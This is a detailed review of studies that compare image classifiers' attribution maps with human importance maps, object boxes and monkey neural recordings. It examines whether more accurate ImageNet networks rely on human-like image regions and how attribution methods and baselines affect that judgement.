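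Each observer's accuracy is plotted against the share of important pixels visible. Fel and colleagues scaled each curve by the observer's accuracy on intact pictures, because people under time pressure make mistakes even when they see the whole picture. They then measured the distance between the network's curve and the human curve. A small distance means that revealing a few more pixels helps the network about as much as it helps a person.

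There was again a trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to people. BagNet33 came closest to the human curve, while a standard ViT needed more of the important pixels than people did to reach comparable accuracy. This result is odd because BagNet33 cannot use the arrangement of large parts. One possible explanation is that it classifies small patches anyway, so it loses little when most of the picture is hidden. If so, the experiment measures how well an observer classifies images from fragments, and a close match with people is weak evidence that the network combines the fragments as people do.

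The timed experiment also seems to measure something different from the map comparisons. Among the networks that Fel and colleagues hadn't retrained on human maps, scores in this experiment had a correlation of 0.51 with ClickMe scores but only 0.21 with Clicktionary scores. The second correlation wasn't statistically significant, even though the timed experiment and Clicktionary used the same photographs and human maps. A network that relies on the regions people find important is therefore only slightly more likely, if at all, to respond to them as people do, so the three declines support one another less strongly than three measurements of a single property would.

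### Noisy gradients

A vanilla gradient is a scatter of bright dots, whereas a human importance map is a smooth patch, so the two could correlate weakly even if all the dots lay around the right part of the object. If this affected all networks equally, the scores would be too low but the ranking would be correct. But if newer networks have noisier gradients, the decline could come from that noise and not from what the networks rely on.

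To test this, Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16 before correlating them. Shrinking a map merges neighbouring pixels, so a cluster of dots becomes a patch. The trade-off remained at both sizes. Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), repeats the 16-fold result but adds no evidence.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that noise can lower scores without changing the ranking. It studies a different kind of model, comparing human attention with the attention maps of four networks that describe images in words. Choosing the best amount of blur for each network's maps raised its alignment by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points but did not change the ranking. Four networks are a small sample, and attention maps may respond to blurring differently from gradients.

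Blurring and downsampling also help only against random noise. If the gradients of one type of network are systematically bright in the wrong places, a smaller map will be wrong in the same places. A result from Fel and colleagues makes this a serious possibility for transformers. The gradients of their ViT had an alignment of 28.7%, but its attention rollout, a map that combines the attention weights from all layers, had a correlation of 0.393 with the ClickMe maps. That is a score of 39% if the figure is already divided by human agreement, and 60% if it isn't. Either score is higher than that of DenseNet121, the best of the 84 networks by gradients.

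Attention rollout isn't necessarily the better map. It doesn't depend on the class being explained, and it hardly changed when Fel and colleagues retrained the ViT to match human maps, even though the gradients changed a lot. But the choice of method changes the ViT's score by about 11 or 31 points, depending on how one interprets the 0.393, and either figure is large compared with the 16-point decline from DenseNet121 to ConvNeXt.

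The first Clicktionary study had already found a similar problem in a CNN, VGG16. Linsley and colleagues compared the human maps with three kinds of map from this network. Maps from sensitivity analysis, the family of methods that includes gradients, had a correlation of 0.03 with the human maps. For class activation mapping, the correlation was 0.10 in one experiment and 0.06 in the other. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, it was 0.33. For comparison, the raw correlations of DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt differ by only about 0.11.

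The downsampling check therefore addresses the objection that gradients are speckled, but not the broader objection that another attribution method could rank the networks differently. Comparisons among similar CNNs seem more reliable than comparisons between CNNs and transformers.

### Accuracy and everything that changed with it

Fel and colleagues compared finished networks from different laboratories and years, rather than tracking alignment as a single network became more accurate. The networks also differed in size, design, training data and training method. Any of these could have lowered alignment, and accuracy itself may have had no effect.

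Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling alignment. The networks may have become better than people at the task and so have found useful features that people don't use. Or they may increasingly exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. Fel and colleagues consider the second equally likely because of the errors in ImageNet's labels. Both explanations predict falling alignment, so the alignment scores cannot distinguish between them.

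When Fel and colleagues retrained networks on human importance maps, both accuracy and alignment improved. High accuracy therefore doesn't require low alignment, and the training method is a more plausible cause of low alignment than accuracy is.

A human study of six vision transformers points in the same direction. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares two older transformers trained on labelled photographs with four foundation models, which learn from broad collections of images before being adapted to a particular task. It used 13,400 responses from 377 people to measure how easily they could interpret the models' internal features. The foundation models' features were generally harder to interpret than those of the older models of the same size. Performance on later tasks didn't explain the difference, but how local the features were helped predict it. This is only indirect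 evidence about the ClickMe result, because being able to interpret a feature doesn't mean people would use it.

### Models released after 2022

The 84 networks had all appeared by 2022. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of models from TIMM, a public library, in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. They report that 111 models, or 30%, had human-level accuracy, which implies a total of about 370. Another four, all from the EVA family, were more accurate than people.

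They measured accuracy with a corrected version of ImageNet that accepts several labels for a photograph with several objects, so a model gains less from guessing which of two visible objects the original label names. Five people had spent a year labelling most of the validation images, which provides a human score for comparison.

The study uses the ClickMe maps and two datasets of recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects. For the recordings, the researchers fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity of a network's units, then test it on images left out of the fitting. The better the predictions, the higher the network's neural alignment.

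| Dataset | What the models are compared with | Model at which the trend reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score, a public benchmark | Neurons' responses to whole images | VOneGRCNN-52e-full, a recurrent CNN, at about 70% accuracy |
| Spatially mapped recordings | Neurons' responses to each part of an image | TResNet, a CNN designed to run fast |
| ClickMe | Regions that people marked as important | An adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 |

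In all three, alignment first rises with accuracy and then falls. The highest alignment with the ClickMe maps is about 50%, compared with 38% in 2022. Linsley and colleagues describe this figure as the share of variance explained, but the original ClickMe study used similar words for a correlation divided by human agreement, so it may be the same kind of score as before. This time the models' maps were smoothed gradients, which are averaged over several slightly altered copies of a photograph, so the decline evidently doesn't depend on using the raw, speckled gradients.

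Linsley and colleagues associate the decline with models that match or exceed human accuracy. This doesn't fit the Brain-Score results very well, since the decline there starts at about 70% top-1 accuracy, below the 76% of a standard ResNet-50 and well before networks could compete with people. The trend lines also follow the best-aligned models at each level of accuracy, so they may not describe the average model.

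To find out which design choices matter, Linsley and colleagues split the models at the turning point and ran an analysis of variance on each group, which estimates how much each factor accounts for differences in a score. The factors included architecture type, number of layers and parameters, input image size and kind of training data. Training data and training methods were significantly related to alignment with human maps among the less accurate models, but not among the more accurate ones. Similarly, for the spatially mapped recordings, accuracy and the amount of training data predicted neural alignment in the less accurate group, while no design choice predicted it in the more accurate group.

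So none of the usual ways of improving a model, such as adding layers or data, reliably made the stronger models more human-like. For the same reason, the analysis couldn't identify what had lowered their alignment. If a particular kind of training data had caused the decline, it would probably have stood out as a factor among the more accurate models.

### The neural recordings

The spatially mapped results build on *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the Brown group and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. The study tested 135 networks on neural recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey looked at many points of the same photographs, so the researchers could map which parts of a picture made the neurons respond. In this respect the recordings resemble a human importance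 map, but they come from neurons instead of mouse clicks.

The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and contextual cues that go with faces. The best-fitting units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background. This agrees with Fel and colleagues' finding that networks rely on context more than people do.

However, each monkey saw only 14 photographs, and the researchers placed the electrodes in areas chosen for their response to faces. The networks might rank differently when compared with neurons that respond to boats or shovels.

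The individual examples also don't establish that alignment got worse. In the 2023 study, a ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons' responses as well as a ResNet with 84.9%. In the 2025 study, EVA-02 from 2023 was level with MobileNetV3 from 2019. Both pairs show that years of progress on ImageNet brought no net gain in neural alignment, which fits either a plateau or a rise followed by a fall. The 2025 abstract describes alignment more carefully, as "plateauing—and in some cases worsening".

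### Evidence from other groups

Most of this evidence comes from one research group. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre of Brown University co-authored the work on both games, the 84-network comparison, the 2023 neural study and the 2025 paper. As of October 2026, nobody outside the group appears to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of the ClickMe trade-off. The group has released its data and code, so other researchers could rerun the comparison with different attribution methods, but an independent test would also need new human maps.

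Other researchers also use the ClickMe maps. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) follows the procedure of Fel and colleagues to score a series of classifiers trained with different weights on modelling the images and labelling them. The paper treats ClickMe as an established benchmark, but it doesn't test whether alignment falls as ImageNet accuracy rises across ordinary networks.

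Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) come closest to challenging these findings in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They studied how the size of a model and of its training set affects its resemblance to primate vision. As models and datasets grew, alignment with the brain levelled off, but alignment with behaviour kept improving and was strongly correlated with task performance. Behaviour here means the decisions that observers make about images, not the regions they rely on. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because a network can come to agree with people about what a picture shows while using other parts of it. The behavioural result does count against any general claim that more accurate networks are becoming less human-like.

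An adversarially trained network ranked first in the 2025 ClickMe comparison, but greater robustness may not make networks more human-like. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares the judgements of 17 robust ImageNet classifiers with those of people on 1,008 images. All 17 agreed with people more than chance would predict, but less than people agreed with one another, and the more robust classifiers were no better aligned with people than the less robust ones.

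## Do more accurate models rely more on the labelled object?

A network can use the right object and still miss the parts that people clicked on, so the labelled object is an easier standard than a human importance map. Even by this standard, higher top-1 accuracy doesn't reliably bring higher alignment scores. Networks with almost equal accuracy have widely different alignment scores, and one small network that misclassifies more than a third of the images scored higher than two of the most accurate networks. It is less clear how much of these differences comes from what the networks rely on and how much comes from the attribution maps.

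### A comparison of 195 networks

The largest comparison against object regions is the ImageNet part of *Explanation Alignment*, which Bang and colleagues presented at a computer vision workshop in 2024. They tested 195 networks from the TIMM library, with between 1 million and 200 million weights and accuracies spanning more than 25 percentage points. They computed vanilla gradients for every network and Grad-CAM maps for the 150 with convolutional layers. They then applied their usual thresholds (one standard deviation above the mean for gradients, 0.5 for Grad-CAM) and compared the maps with the bounding boxes of the validation images.

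Bang and colleagues plotted the scores against accuracy but report no correlation coefficient, overall or within each family of networks. They conclude that accurate networks can have low alignment and that well-aligned networks can be inaccurate. This rules out a tight relationship, but a weak trend in either direction could still exist. Any correlation would also need careful interpretation because the 195 networks are far from independent. More than twenty are versions of ResNet, for example, so popular designs would dominate the result.

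Bang and colleagues suggest that a well-aligned network can be inaccurate because it may rely on a shortcut inside the object, such as colour if all the apples in the training photographs were red.

The paper gives average scores for seven ImageNet networks by both the IoU and the pointing game, whose rankings of the 195 networks largely agree:

| Network | Attribution map | Top-1 accuracy | Mean IoU | Pointing game |
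|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| RegNetX-3.2GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| RegNetY-1.6GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| CaiT-S24 | Vanilla gradient | 85% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| ResNeSt-269e | Vanilla gradient | 85% | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| ResMLP-12 | Vanilla gradient | 78% | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | Vanilla gradient | 63% | 0.13 | 0.78 |

### Equal accuracy, different scores

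The three networks with Grad-CAM scores are all CNNs. RegNetX and RegNetY come from the same family, but RegNetY has extra layers that strengthen or weaken whole feature maps depending on the image. Both are within about one percentage point of ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy, yet the mean IoU ranges from 0.35 to 0.57.

Part of that range may come from how much of the picture each map highlights. Bang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 after finding that the average value of a Grad-CAM map varied from nearly 0 for some networks to almost 1 for others. With that threshold, most of the picture is highlighted for some networks and very little for others, and this difference alone changes the IoU.

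The pointing game avoids this problem. The two RegNets score almost the same on it (0.88 and 0.89), so the 0.10 gap between their IoU scores is weak evidence that they rely on different things. ConvNeXt-Tiny scores well below both RegNets on both measures, which is stronger evidence of a difference, and top-1 accuracy does not reflect this difference.

### A small network above two large ones

The vanilla-gradient scores are more surprising. MobileNetV3-Small, a CNN designed for phones, is 22 percentage points less accurate than CaiT-S24 and ResNeSt-269e but has about twice their IoU. Bang and colleagues class MobileNetV3-Small and ResNeSt-269e as CNNs, and CaiT-S24 and ResMLP as transformers, although ResMLP has no attention layers and mixes information between patches with fixed weights. Within each family, the less accurate network has the higher score. But four examples chosen to illustrate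 a point cannot establish a trend within families.

The models also differ in input resolution, which Bang and colleagues don't discuss. The CaiT model's full name shows that it takes images 384 pixels wide, while ResMLP-12 takes images 224 pixels wide. TIMM's default settings are 416 pixels for ResNeSt-269e and 224 for the small MobileNetV3. Both low-scoring networks thus take about three times as many input pixels as the high-scoring ones.

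Resolution could affect the scores. When an object spans more pixels, each pixel contributes less to the class score, so the derivatives on the object may be smaller. The top pixel is also picked from three times as many noisy values, so there are more chances for it to be a stray value in the background. These effects may not be large, but comparing only these four networks can't separate the effect of accuracy from those of resolution, depth or size.

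The list of 195 models would allow a better test because it includes five transformers, among them CaiT-S24 and Swin-Base, in both 224-pixel and 384-pixel versions. If the 384-pixel versions scored consistently lower, resolution would be a likely cause of the contrast. Bang and colleagues don't report those pairs separately, though their code is public. Differing resolution isn't a problem for the Grad-CAM contrast, because ConvNeXt-Tiny and both RegNets normally take 224-pixel images.

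Bang and colleagues warn against comparing their CNN scores with their transformer scores. Transformers scored lower overall, but their gradients often form rectangular patches, so the difference may come from the shape of the maps. The warning applies to comparing CaiT with MobileNetV3, but not ResNeSt with MobileNetV3, which are both CNNs.

### The scores against chance

Bang and colleagues give no chance level for ImageNet, so this report estimates it below from the size of the boxes.

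Russakovsky and colleagues report that the object occupies 35.8% of the image in the average ImageNet category. This figure is the area of the bounding box divided by the area of the image, according to the *ImageNet Challenge 2012 Analysis*, a web page by ImageNet. But some images have several boxes, because annotators drew one around every instance of the labelled class. The 50,000 validation images have 64,058 boxes, or 1.28 per image. If the object region includes all of them, it could cover up to about 46% of the average image (1.28 × 35.8%), or less where boxes overlap.

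The top pixel of a random map would therefore land in the object region in roughly 36% to 46% of images. ResNeSt-269e's score of 0.45 is inside that range, CaiT-S24's 0.51 is just above it, and the small MobileNetV3's 0.78 is well above it.

The top pixel of ResNeSt's gradient map is probably a poor guide to where the network gets its information. Taken literally, the ResNeSt score would mean that one of the most accurate networks in the study relies on the object no more than on anything else, which is hard to believe. Russakovsky and colleagues point out that ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, and you can't tell much about a dog's breed from the lawn or sofa it is on. A network with 85% accuracy must get a good deal of its information from the dogs.

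The IoU is harder to interpret because the chance level also depends on the highlighted area, which the paper doesn't report. With a region covering 35.8% of the picture, the same IoU can arise in very different ways:

| IoU | Share highlighted if every highlighted pixel is in the box | Share highlighted if the pixels are scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (CaiT-S24) | 2% | 5% |
| 0.13 (ResMLP-12 and MobileNetV3-Small) | 5% | 17% |

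CaiT's low IoU could therefore mean that its map highlights very few pixels, all of them on the object, although its pointing-game score makes this unlikely.

For Grad-CAM, a map that highlights the whole picture would get an average IoU of 0.36 to 0.46, and no random map can do better than that. RegNetY's 0.57 is clearly above this limit, and RegNetX's 0.47 is barely above it. ConvNeXt-Tiny's 0.35 is about what a map that highlights the whole picture would get. The published score isn't enough to show that ConvNeXt-Tiny relies on the object, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the object either, because a map that highlights less of the picture has a lower chance level.

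Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, which raises the true baseline further. The ImageNet page reports a test of how predictable box positions are. The box from one photograph is copied onto another of the same category, and it counts as a success if its IoU with the correct box is at least 0.5. This succeeds 20.8% of the time, even though the box is placed without looking at the second photograph. On PASCAL VOC, an older collection with smaller objects, the figure is 8.8%. A Grad-CAM map that favoured the middle of the frame would also do better than random on ImageNet, but Bang and colleagues didn't test such a map.

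Careless annotation is unlikely to explain low scores. One worker drew each box, a second checked that it was tight and a third checked that no instance was missing. In a test on ten categories, 99.2% of boxes were accurate and 97.9% of images had a box around every instance.

Object size is a bigger concern. The average box covers about 2% of the image for basketballs and ping-pong balls, but more than half of it for T-shirts and manhole covers. The average is 24.1% in the 537 categories with the smallest objects and about 49% in the other 463, where a top pixel chosen at random would fall inside the box about half the time. Bang and colleagues average over all images, but scores for the small-object categories would be much better evidence of whether a network relies on the object.

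### What a low score means when the shortcut is known

On ImageNet, nobody knows in advance what a network should rely on, so there is no independent way to check a low score. Bang and colleagues made such a check possible in experiments with handwritten digits and faces by building the shortcuts themselves.

In the digit experiment, the network that had learned to use the coloured square had a mean IoU of 0.087 with the digit, against 0.294 for the sound network. On test images with random colours, the top pixel lay in the square in 93.7% of images for the network with the shortcut and in none for the other. The low score on the digit shows only that importance lies elsewhere. The high score on the square shows that it lies there, and the fall in accuracy when the colours changed confirms that the network depended on the square. ImageNet studies that score only the labelled object have only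 the first of these three pieces of evidence.

The experiment on faces used a more natural shortcut. Bang and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks to tell whether a person was smiling, using photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity images. They trained one network on photographs in which black hair almost always went with a smile and blond hair with no smile, at a ratio of 100 to 1. They trained the other on equal numbers of all four combinations of hair colour and expression.

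| Training photographs | Accuracy, test set with hair bias | Accuracy, balanced test set | IoU with mouth | Top point on mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0.005 | 0% |
| Balanced | 91.8% | 92.4% | 0.175 | 26.3% |

On a test set with the same kind of bias, the biased network scored slightly higher. On the two rare combinations of hair and expression, it was right only 15% and 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. There was already a sign of this problem in its Grad-CAM maps, whose highest point was never on the mouth.

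But the sound network also scored low, with its top point on the mouth in only 26.3% of the photographs. When it missed, the map had often highlighted the cheeks or eyes. These also change when a person smiles, so a network that uses them isn't making a mistake. Its score looks poor only because the region leaves out most of the useful parts of the face, so the score is informative only when compared with the other network's.

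Bang and colleagues then trained three copies of the balanced network with the same design and photographs. The copies reached 92% to 93% accuracy, but their maps differed greatly. The top point was on the mouth in 84% of images for one copy, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, where it was most often on the nose. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could explain some of this difference, because the nose is right above the mouth and a shift of a single cell could move the top point from one to the other.

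ImageNet studies usually score only one trained copy of each network. If the random starting weights and the order of the training images can shift a map this much, some of the difference between two ImageNet networks may be due to chance rather than their design or accuracy. Scoring several copies of each network would show how much. The differences between the three copies disappeared when Bang and colleagues scored them against a larger region, all the skin of the face. Every copy's top point was inside that region more than 99% of the time.

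### Alignment and transfer to new images

Bang and colleagues found no correlation between a network's alignment on ImageNet and its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories. They trained only a simple classifier on top of each network, as in Kornblith and colleagues' frozen-network experiments, but with one labelled example per category. If relying on the object is a sign of better recognition, well-aligned networks should also do better on new tasks like this one.

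They suggest that alignment may not predict how well a network generalises, or that CIFAR-100 may be too easy a test because its images usually contain a single object. The second explanation is plausible because such images have little background to mislead a network that relies on it. A better test would put familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, where relying on the object should help.

### Four networks under two kinds of map

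*Shared Interest...Sometimes* (Morrison, Mehra and Perer, 2023) compared fewer networks but checked whether the choice of attribution method changes how they rank. It compared two CNNs, ResNet-101 and EfficientNet-B6, with two transformers, Swin and CaiT, in versions of similar size and accuracy. The researchers tested them on 100 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 20 categories. Instead of boxes, they used masks that another group had made by combining the regions people marked as important.

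For each network they made a Grad-CAM map and an XRAI map. XRAI divides the picture into segments and ranks the segments by how much attribution they contain. The mean IoU scores were:

| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | CNN | 0.189 | 0.221 |

Swin ranked first with Grad-CAM and last with XRAI, although the network and its predictions were the same. The size of the highlighted area doesn't explain this. *Shared Interest* also defines saliency coverage, the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the human mask, and Swin's fell from 51% with Grad-CAM to 26% with XRAI. The two methods highlight different regions as important, so at least one of them must be misleading about what Swin relies on.

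Morrison and colleagues conclude in their abstract that CNNs matched people better than transformers did with XRAI, and that transformers matched them better with Grad-CAM. Their scores support only the XRAI claim. With Grad-CAM, Swin's lead over ResNet-101 wasn't statistically significant, CaiT scored lowest, and the two transformers averaged 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the two CNNs.

They call the study preliminary, and it can't show a trend with only four networks of similar accuracy. It does show that the ranking of networks can depend on the method. Bang and colleagues' scores for 195 networks also changed with the method, so the same caution applies to them.

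### Pixel masks instead of boxes

Pixel masks now exist for part of ImageNet, but recent studies have mostly used object regions to compare attribution methods rather than networks. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses ImageNet masks to score several methods on a single vision transformer. Its own method beat two competitors on all three localisation scores and roughly matched a third method, which has to be optimised separately for each image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) covers six architectures but also compares methods, and reports higher IoU scores for its own. In both studies, changing the method raised the score on the same network.

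Cedro and Chlebus compared networks of different sizes against pixel masks, but on pet photos and chest X-rays. No study as large as Bang and colleagues' appears to have scored ImageNet networks against pixel masks and related the scores to top-1 accuracy.

*Where Not to Learn* (2026) comes closer, with masks from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlined objects. It reports top-1 accuracy and the pointing game for a ResNet, a ViT and CLIP (a model trained on images with text). It also reports accuracy on only the images where the attribution falls on the object. This helps test whether a given network is right more often when its map is on the object, which is a different comparison from the one across networks. Even if it is, the cause would remain unclear, because photographs with a large, clear object are easier to classify and their maps are also more likely to fall on the object.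 The two could therefore go together even if the map were unrelated to how the network made its prediction. The paper says that such figures show an association and not that the object caused the prediction.

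## Why do some accurate models score no better than untrained ones?

Nobody appears to have shown that accurate ImageNet networks score no better than untrained ones on attribution maps, because no study seems to have scored trained and untrained copies of the same networks with the same alignment measure. There is evidence, however, that some accurate networks barely beat a map that ignores the photograph, and that a CNN's feature maps show roughly where the object is even before training. Either finding can make an accurate network seem to have learned nothing about which parts of an image matter, even though the attribution map may be at fault.

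### Uniform maps, central blobs and random weights

A uniform map gives every pixel the same importance, regardless of the photograph or the network, so its score depends only on how much of the picture the object fills.

A central blob also ignores the photograph, but centre bias raises its score. Half of the 84 networks that Fel and colleagues compared with ClickMe maps scored no better than such a blob. An attribution method can have the same bias built in. *SAM* (2020) criticises a method that searches for the part of an image whose removal lowers the class score, because the search starts from a circular mask, which already favours the centred objects of ImageNet.

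An untrained network differs from both because its map depends on the photograph. Its weights are random, but its architecture is intact, so edges and contrast still pass through the filters. Its map may trace the hull of a speedboat even though the network can't tell a speedboat from a canoe.

If a trained network scores only as well as the uniform map, its score is no evidence that it relies on the object. If it scores higher than the uniform map but not the central blob, its maps may just favour the middle of the frame. If it scores higher than the blob but not its own untrained copy, the extra agreement may come from the architecture rather than training.

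### How well an untrained network locates objects

The closest thing to the missing comparison is an experiment in *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021). Cao and Wu passed photographs through a ResNet-50 and added together its last 2,048 feature maps, each a grid of 7 × 7 cells. They treated every cell above the average as part of the object and turned the result into a box, which counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.5. They did this once with ImageNet-trained weights and three times with different random weights. For comparison, they tested a vision transformer and class activation mapping, which weights each feature map by how much it counts towards a class.

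| Network and map | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, untrained | Bird photographs, trained | Bird photographs, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, summed feature maps | 51.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| ViT-Base, summed feature maps | 50.9% | 40.5% | 48.6% | 31.9% |
| ResNet-50, class activation mapping | 52.9% | 33.8% | 50.0% | 26.0% |

A box around the whole photograph scores 38.8% on ImageNet and 19.1% on the bird images. On ImageNet, the trained ResNet-50 beats this baseline by 13.1 percentage points and the untrained one beats it by 9.4, which is 72% of the trained model's improvement. On the bird images, the untrained ResNet-50 achieves 88% of the trained model's improvement. The untrained ViT is only 1.7 points above the baseline on ImageNet, compared with 12.1 for the trained one.

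Summed feature maps are not attribution maps, because the sum gives every feature map the same weight whatever the class. It shows where the network responds strongly, not what mattered to the answer "speedboat". Class activation mapping does depend on the class, and with random weights it scores far lower than the summed feature maps. Random weights count some feature maps for the class and others against it, so much of the signal presumably cancels out. On ImageNet, the method scores even lower than a box around the whole photograph, though it scores higher than the box on the birds. Cao and Wu's result is therefore good evidence that untrained CNNs respond to objects, but it doesn't show that their attribution maps would score well.

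Cao and Wu also didn't test a fixed central box, which would probably be harder to beat than a box around the whole photograph. The whole-photograph box is correct only when the object's box covers at least half the picture. A central box covering 60% of the picture would be correct for an object that fills the frame, and for any object whose box lies inside the central box and covers at least 30% of the picture. Part of the untrained ResNet-50's lead could therefore come from centre bias.

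A second experiment gives some evidence that the untrained network's maps contain information about objects. Cao and Wu trained networks to match two altered versions of the same photograph, and replaced patches of one version with patches from another photograph. With 10,000 training images, the trained network later scored 73.2 on an object-detection test when an untrained network had chosen which patches to keep as the object, and 72.0 with random selection. With 50,000 images, the scores were 77.9 and 77.4. The gains are small, and keeping the central patches might have helped as well.

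Six untrained CNNs had localisation scores on ImageNet of 34.6% for AlexNet, 40.0% for VGG-11, 40.8% for VGG-16, 41.4% for VGG-19, 48.2% for ResNet-50 and 52.2% for Inception v3. Cao and Wu point out that the networks' classification accuracy after training follows the same order. The three VGG scores are too close for their order to mean much, but the overall pattern suggests that better localisation could go with higher accuracy across architectures even if training did nothing to improve localisation. The untrained Inception v3 scored slightly higher than the trained ResNet-50. Researchers who find a positive correlation between accuracy and alignment would therefore need to subtract each architecture's untrained score before attributing the correlation to what the networks learned.

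### Why random filters respond to objects

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, show how edges can appear in the gradients of a very simple network with random weights. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale image, replaces negative responses with zero (an operation called ReLU) and adds up the rest:

score = Σ max(0, response at *i*, *j*), summed over all positions

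Let *a* be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it isn't, and let *w* be the filter's weights. The derivative for one pixel is then

∂score / ∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i + k, j + l) × w(k, l), summed over *k* and *l* from −1 to 1

On a smooth stretch of water, the nine neighbouring responses are either all positive or all negative, so the derivative is the same at every pixel, either the sum of the nine weights or zero. At the edge of the hull, some of the nine responses are positive and others are not, so the derivative takes other values and the outline becomes visible, whatever the weights are.

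The outline isn't necessarily brighter than the water, because the sum of all nine weights can be larger than the partial sums at the edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

To explain this in deep CNNs, Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects and that ReLU is more likely to zero out smooth regions as a network gets deeper. Their tests support the part about depth. On ImageNet, an untrained ResNet-50 with only one block of layers in each stage scored 42.1%, the standard version scored 48.2%, and a version with twice as many blocks scored 50.0%.

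The evidence about ReLU is more mixed. When Cao and Wu replaced it with the arctangent function, the score fell to 36.6%, below the baseline of a box around the whole image. But replacing it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, lowered the score by only 2.7 points on ImageNet, though by 19.2 points on the birds. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never outputs exactly zero, scored 51.0%, slightly more than ReLU, so completely suppressing smooth regions doesn't seem necessary. Cao and Wu note that the functions that work well all suppress negative values and let positive ones grow without limit, which would let textured regions stand out.

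*When CNNs Meet Random RNNs* (2020) gives a related reason from Saxe and colleagues (2011). Even with random weights, convolution followed by pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, picks out particular spacings of light and dark wherever they occur. A boat with railings and windows has many more of these patterns than calm water does.

Research on brain alignment also suggests that this head start depends on the architecture. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* reports that ResNets and EfficientNets had high neural alignment before training, whereas ConvNeXts and ViTs needed more training before theirs began to rise. With enough training data, the architectures ended up at similar levels. Cao and Wu's localisation scores follow the same pattern, with ResNet-50 and ViT-Base eight points apart before training and one point apart after it. ConvNeXt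 is also a CNN, so convolution alone doesn't guarantee high alignment before training.

### Does the map depend on the trained weights?

An untrained network can also be used to test the attribution method. If a method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and an untrained copy, that map can't show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea in a weight-randomisation test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the new map with the original at each step. They also randomised each layer on its own. Their networks included an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

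Vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass. Guided Backprop failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without training.

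When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of Integrated Gradients attributions, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. When they used only the magnitudes, a clear correlation remained, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so the map shows the photograph's bright and dark areas even if the gradient is random. Most alignment scores use magnitudes, so they keep the part of the map that survives randomisation.

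The choice of similarity measure can also affect whether a method passes. On SSIM, which compares the brightness and structure of two images patch by patch, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new images. Gradients and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided Backprop still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, which would look like a sensible explanation to a casual observer.

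Neither test measures alignment, because a map can change a lot when the weights change and still lie on the object both times, or miss it both times. Vanilla gradients depend on the weights, but we can't tell from this whether training moves them towards the object.

### Objections to the weight-randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ordinary images make the test misleading. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, and many ImageNet photographs show a single object near the centre. A correct map for the trained network highlights that object, but an untrained network may respond to it too because nothing else in the picture has much structure. The two maps would then look alike even if the attribution method were faithful. For the same reason, a network could rely entirely on the object in such photographs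 and still get an alignment score little better than its untrained copy's.

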